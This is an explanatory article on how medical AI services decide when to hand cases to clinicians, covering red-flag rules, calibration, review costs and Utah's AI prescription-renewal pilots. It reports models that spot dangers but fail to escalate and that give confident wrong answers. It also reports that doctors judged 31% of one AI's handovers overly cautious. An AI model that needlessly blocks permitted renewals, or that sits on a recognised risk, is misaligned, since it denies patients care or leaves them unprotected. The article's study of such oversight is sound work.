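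A red-flag rule hands a case over whenever a listed symptom or fact appears, such as drooling with a sore throat. Doctors can read and correct the rule, but it has to match what patients type. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, wrote rules that search for set phrases, then tested them on 30 phrases and 30 rewordings. The rules caught every original and none of the rewordings. "Shortness of breath" set off an alarm, but "dyspnea" did not. The researchers deliberately chose rewordings that the rules did not cover, so the rules would not miss every rewording from real patients. The rules also raised false alarms. "Pharmacy, lot number" set off a rule for a numb arm because it contains the letters "arm" and "numb".

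A language model handles varied wording better, but it may recognise a danger and still not act on it. Zheng and colleagues gave five small open models 320 invented test episodes, 100 of which required a handover. Even when instructed to watch for risks, the models missed between 32% and 97% of the handovers. One model correctly named the signs of an overactive thyroid but then asked a clarifying question instead of handing the case over. Telling the models that a missed handover was worse than an unnecessary one reduced one model's misses from 48% to 32% but raised another's from 36% to 48%.

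When the researchers added their phrase rules to the models' judgement, the misses fell to 12% to 24%, and the system needlessly handed over 7% to 17% of the other episodes. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the rules knowing the test cases. One researcher also set all the correct answers without a clinician checking them, and commercial services use much larger models.

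An exclusion list keeps the AI from handling certain patients or drugs, such as patients under 18 or requests for opioids. It can work before the chat begins and does not rely on the AI's judgement of symptoms. But it fails if the fact that would exclude a patient comes up late or never, as with the two Boston patients whose conversations turned to pregnancy and mental health. A broad list also excludes people the AI could serve well, such as the man renewing his sertraline.

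A service should hand over any patient who asks for a clinician, but it cannot assume that a patient who doesn't ask is safe. The woman on carbimazole has no reason to ask, and someone with only a cold may ask immediately because they dislike chatbots.

Most rules react to a single message, although concern can build over several. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a program that adds up the risk over time. In invented hospital cases, its score rose gradually before the handover, while the score of a program without memory jumped. Both programs handed the case over at about the same time, so the main benefit would be an earlier warning for a clinician watching several chats.

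### How well confidence matches accuracy

A service can ask the model how sure it is and hand over every case below a threshold. This works best if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure this, researchers group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

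ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and *n* is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 at 60% and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.10 and zero, so the error is 0.05.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 medical exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, at 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063, and GPT-4o had the highest, at 0.127. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration. Averaged across the models, calibration error ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so one confidence threshold for handing cases over may not suit every subject.

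*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when no right answer is available by replacing the correct option in 500 exam questions with "insufficient information".

| Model | Confidence on ordinary questions | Right answers | Confidence with the right answer removed | Chose "insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 83% | 69% | 19% |
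| GPT-4o | 91% | 78% | 86% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 75% | 97% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 50% | 100% | 24% |

GPT-5 looks poor in the last column, but the test is a little unfair because the question still contained all its information, so a model could reasonably reject the claim that some was missing. GPT-5's confidence also fell. It got 81% of the questions wrong, but it was more than 80% confident in a wrong answer on only 19% of all questions. Sending a case to a clinician unless confidence was above 80% would therefore have caught roughly three-quarters of its mistakes. The same threshold would have caught none of Mistral's. It would also have sent many of GPT-5's right answers to a clinician, since GPT-5's average confidence on ordinary questions was only 81%.

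Newer models are not always better calibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test outside medicine, GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers with at least 90% confidence. Those answers averaged 98% confidence, but only about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence was closer to its accuracy.

A confidence threshold is also useful only if confidence varies between easy and hard cases. Dolphin and Knowles (2026) tested three cheaper models on photographs taken by patients in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*. The models' confidence in their first diagnosis hardly varied, and its correlation with the dermatologists' confidence was only 0.05 to 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. Calibration was best for skin questions in Boie and colleagues' exam set, so good calibration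 on an exam may not carry over to patients. Calibration can also fail on one kind of case. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model that was usually too cautious averaged 73% confidence on cases with conflicting signs of dementia and depression, but got only four of nine right.

Developers can correct overconfidence by rescaling a model's probabilities with a single number. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error in two small models this way. Answers given with 90% confidence are then right closer to 90% of the time, but rescaling does little to improve the model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, could do this to some extent. Its error rate on English questions fell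 from 43.9% to 9.8% when it answered only the 20% it was most confident about. A service using that threshold would have to hand the other 80% over to a clinician.

### Measuring confidence from the model's output

A developer can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it calculates as it writes each token (a word or part of a word), instead of asking the model to state its confidence as a number. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that these probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence, although the difference was slight for GPT-4o.

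Long medical terms can distort this measure. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan et al., 2026) describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a form of drug poisoning. The model gave the first token, "Ant", a low probability but gave the later tokens very high ones, because the rest of the term was easy to predict after "Ant". The average probability was 75%, which overstated the model's confidence in the diagnosis.

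Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, used a model's answer probabilities to produce a set of plausible answers, a method called conformal prediction. The developer uses questions with known answers to choose a cut-off so that the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. A service could then hand over any case with more than one answer in its set. In the paper's tests, the model was less accurate on questions with larger sets. But in Mariya's study the sets contained 63% to 89% of all the options on average, so this trigger would send most cases to a clinician. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which an ordinary consultation does not have, and answer probabilities, which OpenAI does not release for its reasoning models.

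Ren and colleagues propose checking whether the patient has provided enough information. Their program, MedConf, looks up the usual signs of the suspected disease and marks each one as present, missing or contradicted. Given only stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it gives appendicitis a confidence of 30 out of 100 because important signs are missing. In their tests, it separated right diagnoses from wrong ones better than existing methods. It might not have helped the woman on carbimazole, because a list of the usual signs of a viral sore throat would probably not mention thyroid drugs.

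### Comparing answers

Another approach is to give the model the same case several times and hand the case over if the answers differ. But a model can repeat a mistake. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports only a fever. The model may answer "flu" every time because flu is common in its training data, even though a cold or pneumonia would fit as well. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a test with medical images, Qwen3-VL-32B's repeated answers agreed completely, which gave a confidence score of 100%, but only 80% were right. Rewording the patient's message each time might be a better test, since *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that clinically irrelevant changes in wording can alter a model's advice.

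Separate models disagree more often, perhaps too often to be useful. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 the same 50 invented cases, each in four versions with different levels of completeness. Each model could diagnose, ask for another fact or pass the case to a clinician. The models disagreed on what to do in 137 of the 200 versions, including 37 of the 50 complete ones. Qwen often differed from the other two because it asked for more facts in half of the complete versions. A service that handed over every disagreement would therefore keep less than a third of the 200 versions.

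A service can also have a second model check the first one's advice, as g-AMIE does to stop individual advice from reaching the patient. The checker can look for a missed red flag or an unasked question, but it reads the same transcript and may miss the same things as the first model. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician and two AI judges mostly agreed on what a model had recommended. But in one case the judges read a hedged reply as advice to seek care within 24 to 48 hours, while the clinician thought the reply avoided a decision and the patient needed urgent advice. A service should therefore give the checker a specific question to answer, such as whether the patient has stated all regular medicines, and test the checker on known errors.

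### When review is worth its cost

A trigger tells the service that a case may be risky, but the service must still decide whether a clinician would improve the outcome enough to justify the time. Once harm and cost are added to the earlier comparison of errors caught and right answers spoiled, review pays when:

*p* · *d* · *H* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *G*

On the left, *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and *H* is the harm avoided by catching it. On the right, *c* is the combined burden of the clinician's time and the patient's wait, *f* is the chance that the reviewer makes a correct answer wrong, and *G* is the harm that causes.

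The values in the table are invented, and harm and cost are both in minutes of a doctor's time. In every row, *f* is 1% and *G* is 100.

| Case and type of review | *p* | *d* | *H* | *c* | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cold, doctor approves the text | 2% | 40% | 200 | 12 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Sore calf after a long drive, doctor approves the text | 10% | 2% | 5,000 | 12 | 10.0 | 12.9 |
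| Sore calf after a long drive, examination the same day | 10% | 90% | 5,000 | 60 | 450.0 | 60.9 |

The AI should handle the consultation about the cold alone. It should send the woman with the sore calf for an examination, but asking a doctor to approve the text would not be worth the time, because the doctor can hardly detect a clot by reading it. The values of *H* and *G* are judgements, and people will disagree about them. But even if *H* for the calf were only 1,000, the examination's benefit of 90 would still exceed its cost of about 61.

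The service can also solve the inequality for *p* to find the threshold at which review begins to pay:

*p* = (*c* + *fG*) / (*dH* + *fG*)

This gives 16% for the cold and 1.4% for the calf examination. The AI could handle the cold itself if it was at least 84% sure, but would need to be 98.6% sure to handle the calf. A model that states 98% confidence but is right only 82% of the time would keep the cold when it should hand it over. For the calf, even the lowest calibration error in Boie and colleagues' study, six percentage points, is several times larger than the 1.4% margin. Stated confidence is too inaccurate to decide such a case, so a fixed rule to always hand over a painful calf after a long journey is safer.

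When Yang and Wu let Qwen ask or hand over, as well as diagnose or abstain, it made two fewer wrong diagnoses and 27 fewer right ones across the 200 situations. This extra caution would be worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis did more than 13 times as much harm as the loss of a right one. Even that assumes the difference in wrong diagnoses is real, which is uncertain with numbers this small.

### Learning to defer

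Learning to defer is a trained version of the review rule. Developers train a program on past cases to decide which to keep and which to pass to an expert, so people don't have to estimate each quantity. In an early paper, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag trained one part of a program to answer and another to decide whether to pass the case on, using samples of the expert's decisions. Such a program can learn that the expert also does badly on some cases, so passing those on gains little. A confidence threshold doesn't account for the expert's errors because it depends only on *p*.

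*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives the cost of deferring as α + β when the expert is wrong and β when the expert is right. Here β is the fixed cost of consulting the expert, like *c*, and α is the weight given to the expert's mistakes. If α is 1 and a mistake by the AI also costs 1, deferring pays when:

*p* > *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f* + β

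The first two terms on the right are the errors the expert misses and the right answers the expert changes to wrong ones. Rearranging gives *pd* > β + (1 − *p*)*f*, which is the review rule with *H* and *G* both set to 1.

The method needs cases with known answers, which a new service does not have. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own system, which passes difficult medical texts to a larger language model rather than to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts without such data, learns from experts' answers as they arrive, and accounts for how busy the experts are. However, this method gets feedback only on the cases it defers, and only after they have waited in the queue. A service could also get feedback on the cases the AI kept by sending clinicians a random sample of them.

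### Rare emergencies and the staff they need

Suppose a service handles 10,000 consultations a day and 1% are emergencies. Its trigger for handing a case to a clinician catches 90% of emergencies (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves out 95% of other cases (its specificity). Each day it catches 90 emergencies, misses 10, and needlessly hands over 495 of the 9,900 other patients. Only 90 of the 585 handovers, about 15%, are real emergencies. A clinician who sees five or six false alarms for each real emergency may start to expect false alarms.

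Measured error rates can be worse. *CARE-Bench* tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with and without added prompting. The table applies the model's error rates for urgent care to the same 10,000 patients, with an assumed 20 minutes of clinician time per handover. These are only rough estimates, because the benchmark had a different share of emergencies and a live service may see more obviously mild cases.

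| Trigger | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | Needless handovers | Clinician hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 90 | 10 | 495 | 195 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84 | 16 | 1,406 | 497 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with added prompting | 76 | 24 | 822 | 299 |

With the added prompting, the system saves almost 200 hours of work but misses about eight more emergencies a day. *MATRI* (2026), which describes an assistant for maternal health, recommends measuring both kinds of error and refining the policy with clinicians, because the right balance depends on the setting.

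If each clinician spends six hours a day on handovers, 195 hours requires 33 clinicians. Approving all 10,000 consultations at 12 minutes each would take 2,000 hours and 333 clinicians, so even a trigger with many false alarms saves a lot of work. But 33 clinicians would leave patients waiting. The 585 handovers average 24 an hour, which keeps about eight clinicians busy at a time. If handovers arrive at random and vary widely in length, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 16 minutes with nine clinicians on duty and less than a minute with twelve. Keeping twelve on duty around the clock takes 288 hours a day, or 48 clinicians. A service with an evening rush would need more on duty during those hours.

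### What the clinician receives, and how soon

Models do not reliably write a handover unless someone tells them to. In the study by Hua and colleagues, none of the 12 scripted conversations without the extra instruction contained a structured summary for a clinician, compared with 10 of the 12 with it. The researchers checked only whether a summary was there, not whether it was accurate or useful. Their criteria ask for the timeline, the important positive and negative findings, the missing facts, the remaining uncertainty and the reason for escalation. For the woman with the sore calf, a handover might read:

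- **Patient:** aged 35, at home, with her address and telephone number
- **History:** pain in one calf since a seven-hour drive yesterday
- **Warning signs:** no chest pain, breathlessness or coughing of blood
- **Not asked or not known:** calf measurements, earlier clots, hormonal contraception
- **Advice so far:** do not massage the leg, and call an ambulance if breathless
- **Request:** examination today for a possible clot

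The line for missing facts would also have helped the woman with the sore throat. If her summary had included "regular medicines: not asked", the doctor would have known to ask about them. The full transcript should come with the summary so that the clinician can check the summary against it.

Each handover also needs a deadline. In *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test based on Nigerian primary care, Llama 3.1 8B referred all 100 emergencies, but marked 77 of them for same-day rather than immediate referral. A score that counted any referral as a success would not have shown this delay, which could kill someone with meningitis. A service should measure the time until a clinician speaks to the patient. The AI should put any instruction to call an ambulance in the first sentence of its reply, since Hua and colleagues point out that a patient in pain may not finish reading a long one.

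The AI cannot take responsibility for a patient waiting for a clinician, and the patient may believe that someone is already looking at her case. The service should name a duty clinician who is responsible for everyone waiting. Responsibility for a patient should pass to the treating clinician only when that clinician accepts the case, not when the software sends it.

### When no clinician is free or the patient leaves

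The AI should not finish a risky case itself, even when the queue for a clinician is long. Under Liu and Liu's principle, a system withholds or suspends an action when the conditions supporting it fail, and here an available clinician is one of those conditions. The AI should hold back the prescription, tell the patient how long the wait is, and direct her to an open clinic or emergency department if the wait would exceed the deadline. If the queue keeps growing, the service should stop accepting new patients. Methods that account for congestion, such as that of Saketos and colleagues, may pass on fewer cases when the experts are busy. That is sensible for colds but dangerous for cases with a red flag, which should bypass the calculation.

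Patients may also close the chat before a clinician arrives, perhaps because they feel better or have become too ill to type. The service should ask for a telephone number and location at the start. If the woman with the sore calf stops replying, a clinician should call her, try again if she doesn't answer, and message her to explain plainly that she may have a clot and where to go today. If she had already mentioned breathlessness, the clinician should send an ambulance to her location.

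## AI that acts without case-by-case approval: the Utah pilots

Handover rules matter most when no clinician will read the cases the AI handles itself. Utah is working towards such a service for repeat prescriptions. Its residents can renew some medicines through an AI run by Doctronic, an American telehealth company. Patients confirm that they live in Utah, pick a drug from a list of about 190, answer some questions and pay $4 (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026).

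Under the plan, doctors first approve every renewal, then check renewals after the pharmacy has received them, and finally read only a sample. On Liu and Liu's scale, the service begins at A2 and later moves to A3.

State law lets only licensed professionals prescribe, so Doctronic needed an exemption. Utah grants these through a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that sets aside particular rules for one company for a limited time. The terms are public in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The title still includes the word "draft", but the company, the AI office and the state's licensing division signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. Renewals began that December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), and the state announced the pilot in January. The exemption covers only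 state rules, so it doesn't settle how the federal drug regulator will treat the software.

### Which drugs, and what the AI checks

The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a drug or change a dose. The drug list attached to the agreement includes common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression, plus contraceptive pills, eye drops for glaucoma and vitamins. It also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause fatal bleeding. The agreement excludes controlled drugs, and the company left out all injections.

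Suppose a 58-year-old man has taken amlodipine for his blood pressure for five years and has no refills left. He creates an account and verifies his identity through an outside service, which stops anyone from collecting extra supplies under several accounts. He photographs the bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches his. It then checks Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If his doctor doubled the dose last month, the newer prescription should appear there, and the AI must pass the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

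The medical interview begins only after this. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether he has noticed side effects. It also asks about allergies, new symptoms, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires, and checks his other medicines for interactions. If his answers fit the guidelines, the renewal goes to his pharmacy. He can renew this way only a limited number of times before he has to see a clinician in person or by video.

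The fixed questions reduce the risk of a missed fact, but the patient still has to know the answers.

### How a case reaches a doctor

Part 3B of the agreement provides three ways for a case to reach a doctor. The patient can ask for one at any point. A pharmacist, who can see that an AI issued the renewal, can send it back to one of Doctronic's doctors. The AI itself must hand over a case if it exceeds preset thresholds for complexity, contains conflicting information, or suggests a complication from the drug. The agreement gives no values for those thresholds, so it is unclear whether, for example, one high blood pressure reading should stop the man's renewal.

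In the later phases, a pharmacist may be the only professional who sees a renewal before the patient takes the tablets, even though every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name. This makes the pharmacist's check more important. Pharmacists are good at spotting dangerous drug combinations, but they often cannot see the patient's latest blood test either.

Part 3C sets out the three phases:

- In phase one, for the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
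- In phase two, for the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
- In phase three, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, study the handovers every quarter and examine the system's overall performance once a year.

Published accounts differ on the length of phase one. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives it as the first 250 patients, and Nonalgorithmic as the first 250 requests in each group of drugs. The signed agreement matches the commentary, but the state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now leaves phase one separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has given its approval.

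The change makes phase one much longer. The drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and women's health drugs. If these classes are the groups, doctors must check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can leave phase one. The new rule also makes more medical sense, because 250 correct renewals of allergy tablets would be little evidence of how the AI handles blood thinners.

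Doctors were approving each of the AI's renewals in January, although Fortune (2026) reported that month that it was prescribing with "no doctor required". They were still doing so about seven months into the partnership, when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was in its first phase. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals between January and September. If only those count, at most two groups of drugs could have reached 250 renewals, and none could have completed the 1,000 patients of phase two. Most of the list is therefore probably still in phase one, and the stage at which most renewals go unread had not begun by the end of September.

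The agreement's 12 months ended in late October 2026, and the AI office had to decide whether to continue it. Nonalgorithmic described the service as open to patients on 19 November, so an extension seems likely.

### What the company has reported

Doctronic must send the AI office a monthly report with the number of renewals the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and the share of cases in which the reviewing doctor would have made the same decision (the agreement rate). It must also pass on complaints, any harm it learns of, and redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases. A final report is due within 30 days of the agreement's end. Part 3C names the measures for each phase but sets no minimum score for the AI.

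The first published results cover five months and are based on reviews by Doctronic's own doctors. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor accepted the renewal 97% of the time.

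In 100 typical cases, the AI would recommend 72 renewals. The first doctor would accept about 66 of them, and the second about four more. The company publicises the combined figure of 97%, but the first doctor's 91% is a better guide to what a single reviewing doctor would decide. Neither figure measures how the patients fared.

The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Doctors thought 69% of its clinical handovers were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. That might spare patients needless delays, but it would probably let through some cases that a doctor would have stopped. After such a change, the agreement rate measured earlier would no longer describe the system in use.

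Doctronic probably has a financial reason to escalate less, although the AI office writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". Patients in the pilots can request a free consultation with a doctor, for which Doctronic normally charges $39. A handover that leads to one probably costs the company more than the $4 it earned from the renewal.

A second set of figures covers January to September. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained them from the state, and KUER, a public radio station, published them on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of that report, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, or at most about a quarter. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern.

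These figures also come from the company. In slides for its medical licensing board, Utah listed outside validation of the company's data among its improvements to the pilot. Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians, not an official auditor, are now reviewing the figures.

The low completion rate may be consistent with the earlier 72%. The 2,317 requests probably include some from people who failed the identity check, wanted a drug that was not on the list or gave up halfway, while the 72% seems to cover cases where the AI reached a decision.

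If the 13 disputed renewals were all completed, they made up at least 2.2% of completed renewals, close to the 3% that neither doctor accepted in the first five months. In phase one, the doctors' refusal should stop such a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, but in phase three it would reach the pharmacy. A 10% sample of renewals would include about one of the 13 on average and would have a 25% chance of missing them all. With a 5% sample, that chance would rise to about 51%.

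The published results don't compare the AI's renewals with ordinary ones. Doctors working through renewal requests also make some decisions that two colleagues would reject, and in the Cedars-Sinai study the doctors' decisions scored worse than the AI's. The 13 cases show that the AI makes mistakes worth catching, but not whether it makes more of them than the doctors it would replace.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assessed the pilot after about three months, in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but with so few patients this is weak evidence of safety. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside security testers found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, though the office judged that the pilot's safeguards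 made harm to typical users much less likely.

The office also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. The main hope is that easier renewals will keep people from running out of medicine. Matt Pavelle, another founder, told Fierce Healthcare that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and that about 30% of the problem comes from the difficulty of getting a prescription. Even if both numbers are right, a few hundred renewals are too few to show an effect on deaths. The pilot could measure sooner whether its patients have fewer gaps between refills.

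### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it launched. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and look for side effects and new interactions. Without this, they wrote, patients might stay on outdated or poor treatment for months or years.

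Alan Smith, who chairs the board, gave the example of a blood thinner, which can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer, in an Associated Press story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He said that when he sees people after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed. A patient may not connect an aching stomach with a tablet he has taken safely for years, so a general question about side effects might not reveal the ulcer.

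The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office wrote that the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They invited the board to help review the data and future proposals.

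This reply answers the board's objection only for phase one. The board was worried about renewals without a clinician's reassessment, which begin in phase two. In July, the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). However, the board's standard is stricter than what many patients get now, since a covering doctor may approve a refill with little review of the patient's recent tests. Continuing phase one was defensible because it produced evidence while a doctor could still stop a bad renewal, but the reply gives much less reason to begin phase two.

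The board had a stronger case about being left out. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards criticised particular drugs, the state removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache tablets. Earlier consultation might have kept flecainide off the list. The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the AI office to discuss proposals. Others still want the pilot stopped, including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), which has urged the state to suspend it pending a review of its safety and legality.

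### Laboratory results the AI may not see

Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues object that public materials do not show that the AI can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. Their paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, as summarised by Nonalgorithmic, says that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

Suppose the man on amlodipine also takes metformin for diabetes. A hospital blood test last month showed that his kidneys were working much less well. Metformin can then build up in the body and, in rare cases, make the blood dangerously acidic, so the hospital doctor wrote in the notes that the man should stop taking it. He misunderstood and kept taking it. The pharmacy record still shows an active prescription. When the AI asks whether he has had his usual blood tests, he truthfully answers yes, and the AI renews the metformin.

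Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors in the first five months judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered, so a reviewing doctor might not catch this mistake either. The company would then count the case as agreement. The 91% and 97% figures are therefore weak evidence of how much harm missing records could cause.

The AI office considered the problem in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May. It describes the Surescripts data as a "fill record" and the full medical record as a "clinical narrative". The narrative may include laboratory trends, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis or pregnancy, and a note that another doctor has stopped the drug. The office weighed three options:

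- Doctronic could renew a drug only after retrieving the patient's record or arranging a free telehealth appointment.
- Doctronic would recommend one of these on the first or second visit and record the reason if the patient declined.
- The pilot would continue unchanged.

The office chose the second option. The first would exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and may have no record to retrieve. The office also argued that many clinicians already renew drugs without the full record. Telehealth doctors do so routinely, and a Utah pharmacist can supply an emergency refill of most non-controlled drugs without asking the prescriber.

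The office acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Past results also matter most in long-term disease, because whether a dose is safe may depend on how the patient's kidney function or blood pressure has changed.

The office's other argument is weaker because the drug list includes some drugs that need monitoring. The office wrote that the list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the full record would add only modest protection. But metformin is on the list, and the memorandum's own examples of what the pharmacy record lacks include kidney function in patients on metformin. Levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, is also on the list and needs periodic blood tests.

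The same memorandum proposed stricter rules for several drugs, some of which require the very test results that the AI might not otherwise see.

| Drug | Main danger | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Bleeding | Ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before each refill, and send any "yes" to a doctor. Limit the first supply to 30 days, require a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year, and have current laboratory values on file |
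| Prednisone and similar steroids | High blood sugar, weak bones, suppressed adrenal glands | Never renew a short tapering course automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a doctor's visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug | Disturbed salt levels | Have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill, and require a doctor's visit at day 90 |
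| Flecainide | Dangerous heart rhythms | Remove from the list |

These rules deal with missing records better than the general recommendation does. The man on amlodipine may not need to share his whole record to get another month of tablets, and refusing him could leave his blood pressure untreated. The AI should require a recent kidney result before renewing metformin, as it would require laboratory values for apixaban under the proposal. The memorandum proposes no such condition for metformin or levothyroxine.

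### Psychiatric refills, acne and the other new pilots

Utah has since approved similar pilots with other companies. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low risk but warns of scope creep, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Within a year of the first announcement, the state had expanded from renewing existing prescriptions to a pilot in which an AI can diagnose a condition and recommend the first prescription for it.

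Legion Health's pilot of psychiatric refills excludes benzodiazepines and antipsychotics, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, and a doctor must review the first 250 requests. August AI's pilot also covers refills only. The common rules in the AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions* require a doctor to review every refill before it reaches the pharmacist, until the company meets the benchmarks in its agreement. After that, the AI may send refills directly.

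Nolla Health's pilot goes further by letting the AI assess patients without an existing prescription. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes it as the first state-regulated path for an AI to issue initial acne prescriptions, with doctors still reviewing every case. The AI may recommend only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, or any other acne drug taken by mouth.

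| Pilot | What the AI may do | Who or what it excludes | Review at the start | What allows lighter review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | Controlled drugs, injections, new prescriptions and dose changes | One doctor approves each renewal, with a second consulted after a disagreement | 250 filled prescriptions in a drug group and the state's approval |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs for stable patients | Controlled drugs, antipsychotics, new prescriptions and dose changes | A doctor reviews the first 250 requests | Benchmarks in its agreement |
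| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions | Controlled drugs, new prescriptions and dose changes | A doctor reviews each refill | Benchmarks in its agreement |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose and treat mild acne | Under-18s, severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding and drugs taken by mouth | Two independent doctors approve each prescription | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases |

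A hard stop is a fixed rule that blocks the AI or sends the patient to a clinician, such as Nolla's rule on pregnancy. After the initial phase, Nolla can apply to have doctors review prescriptions in weekly batches after they go out, and eventually to have them check at least 10% each month. A severe adverse event or critical failure must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and the service then returns to full review by doctors.

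Nolla's AI has a broader task than Doctronic's because it has to make a diagnosis, but the task is not clearly more dangerous. A wrong choice of acne cream will usually cause irritation or delay better treatment, whereas a wrongly renewed blood thinner can kill. The exclusions also remove many of the people for whom a mistake would be serious, provided patients answer the questions truthfully and know whether they are pregnant.

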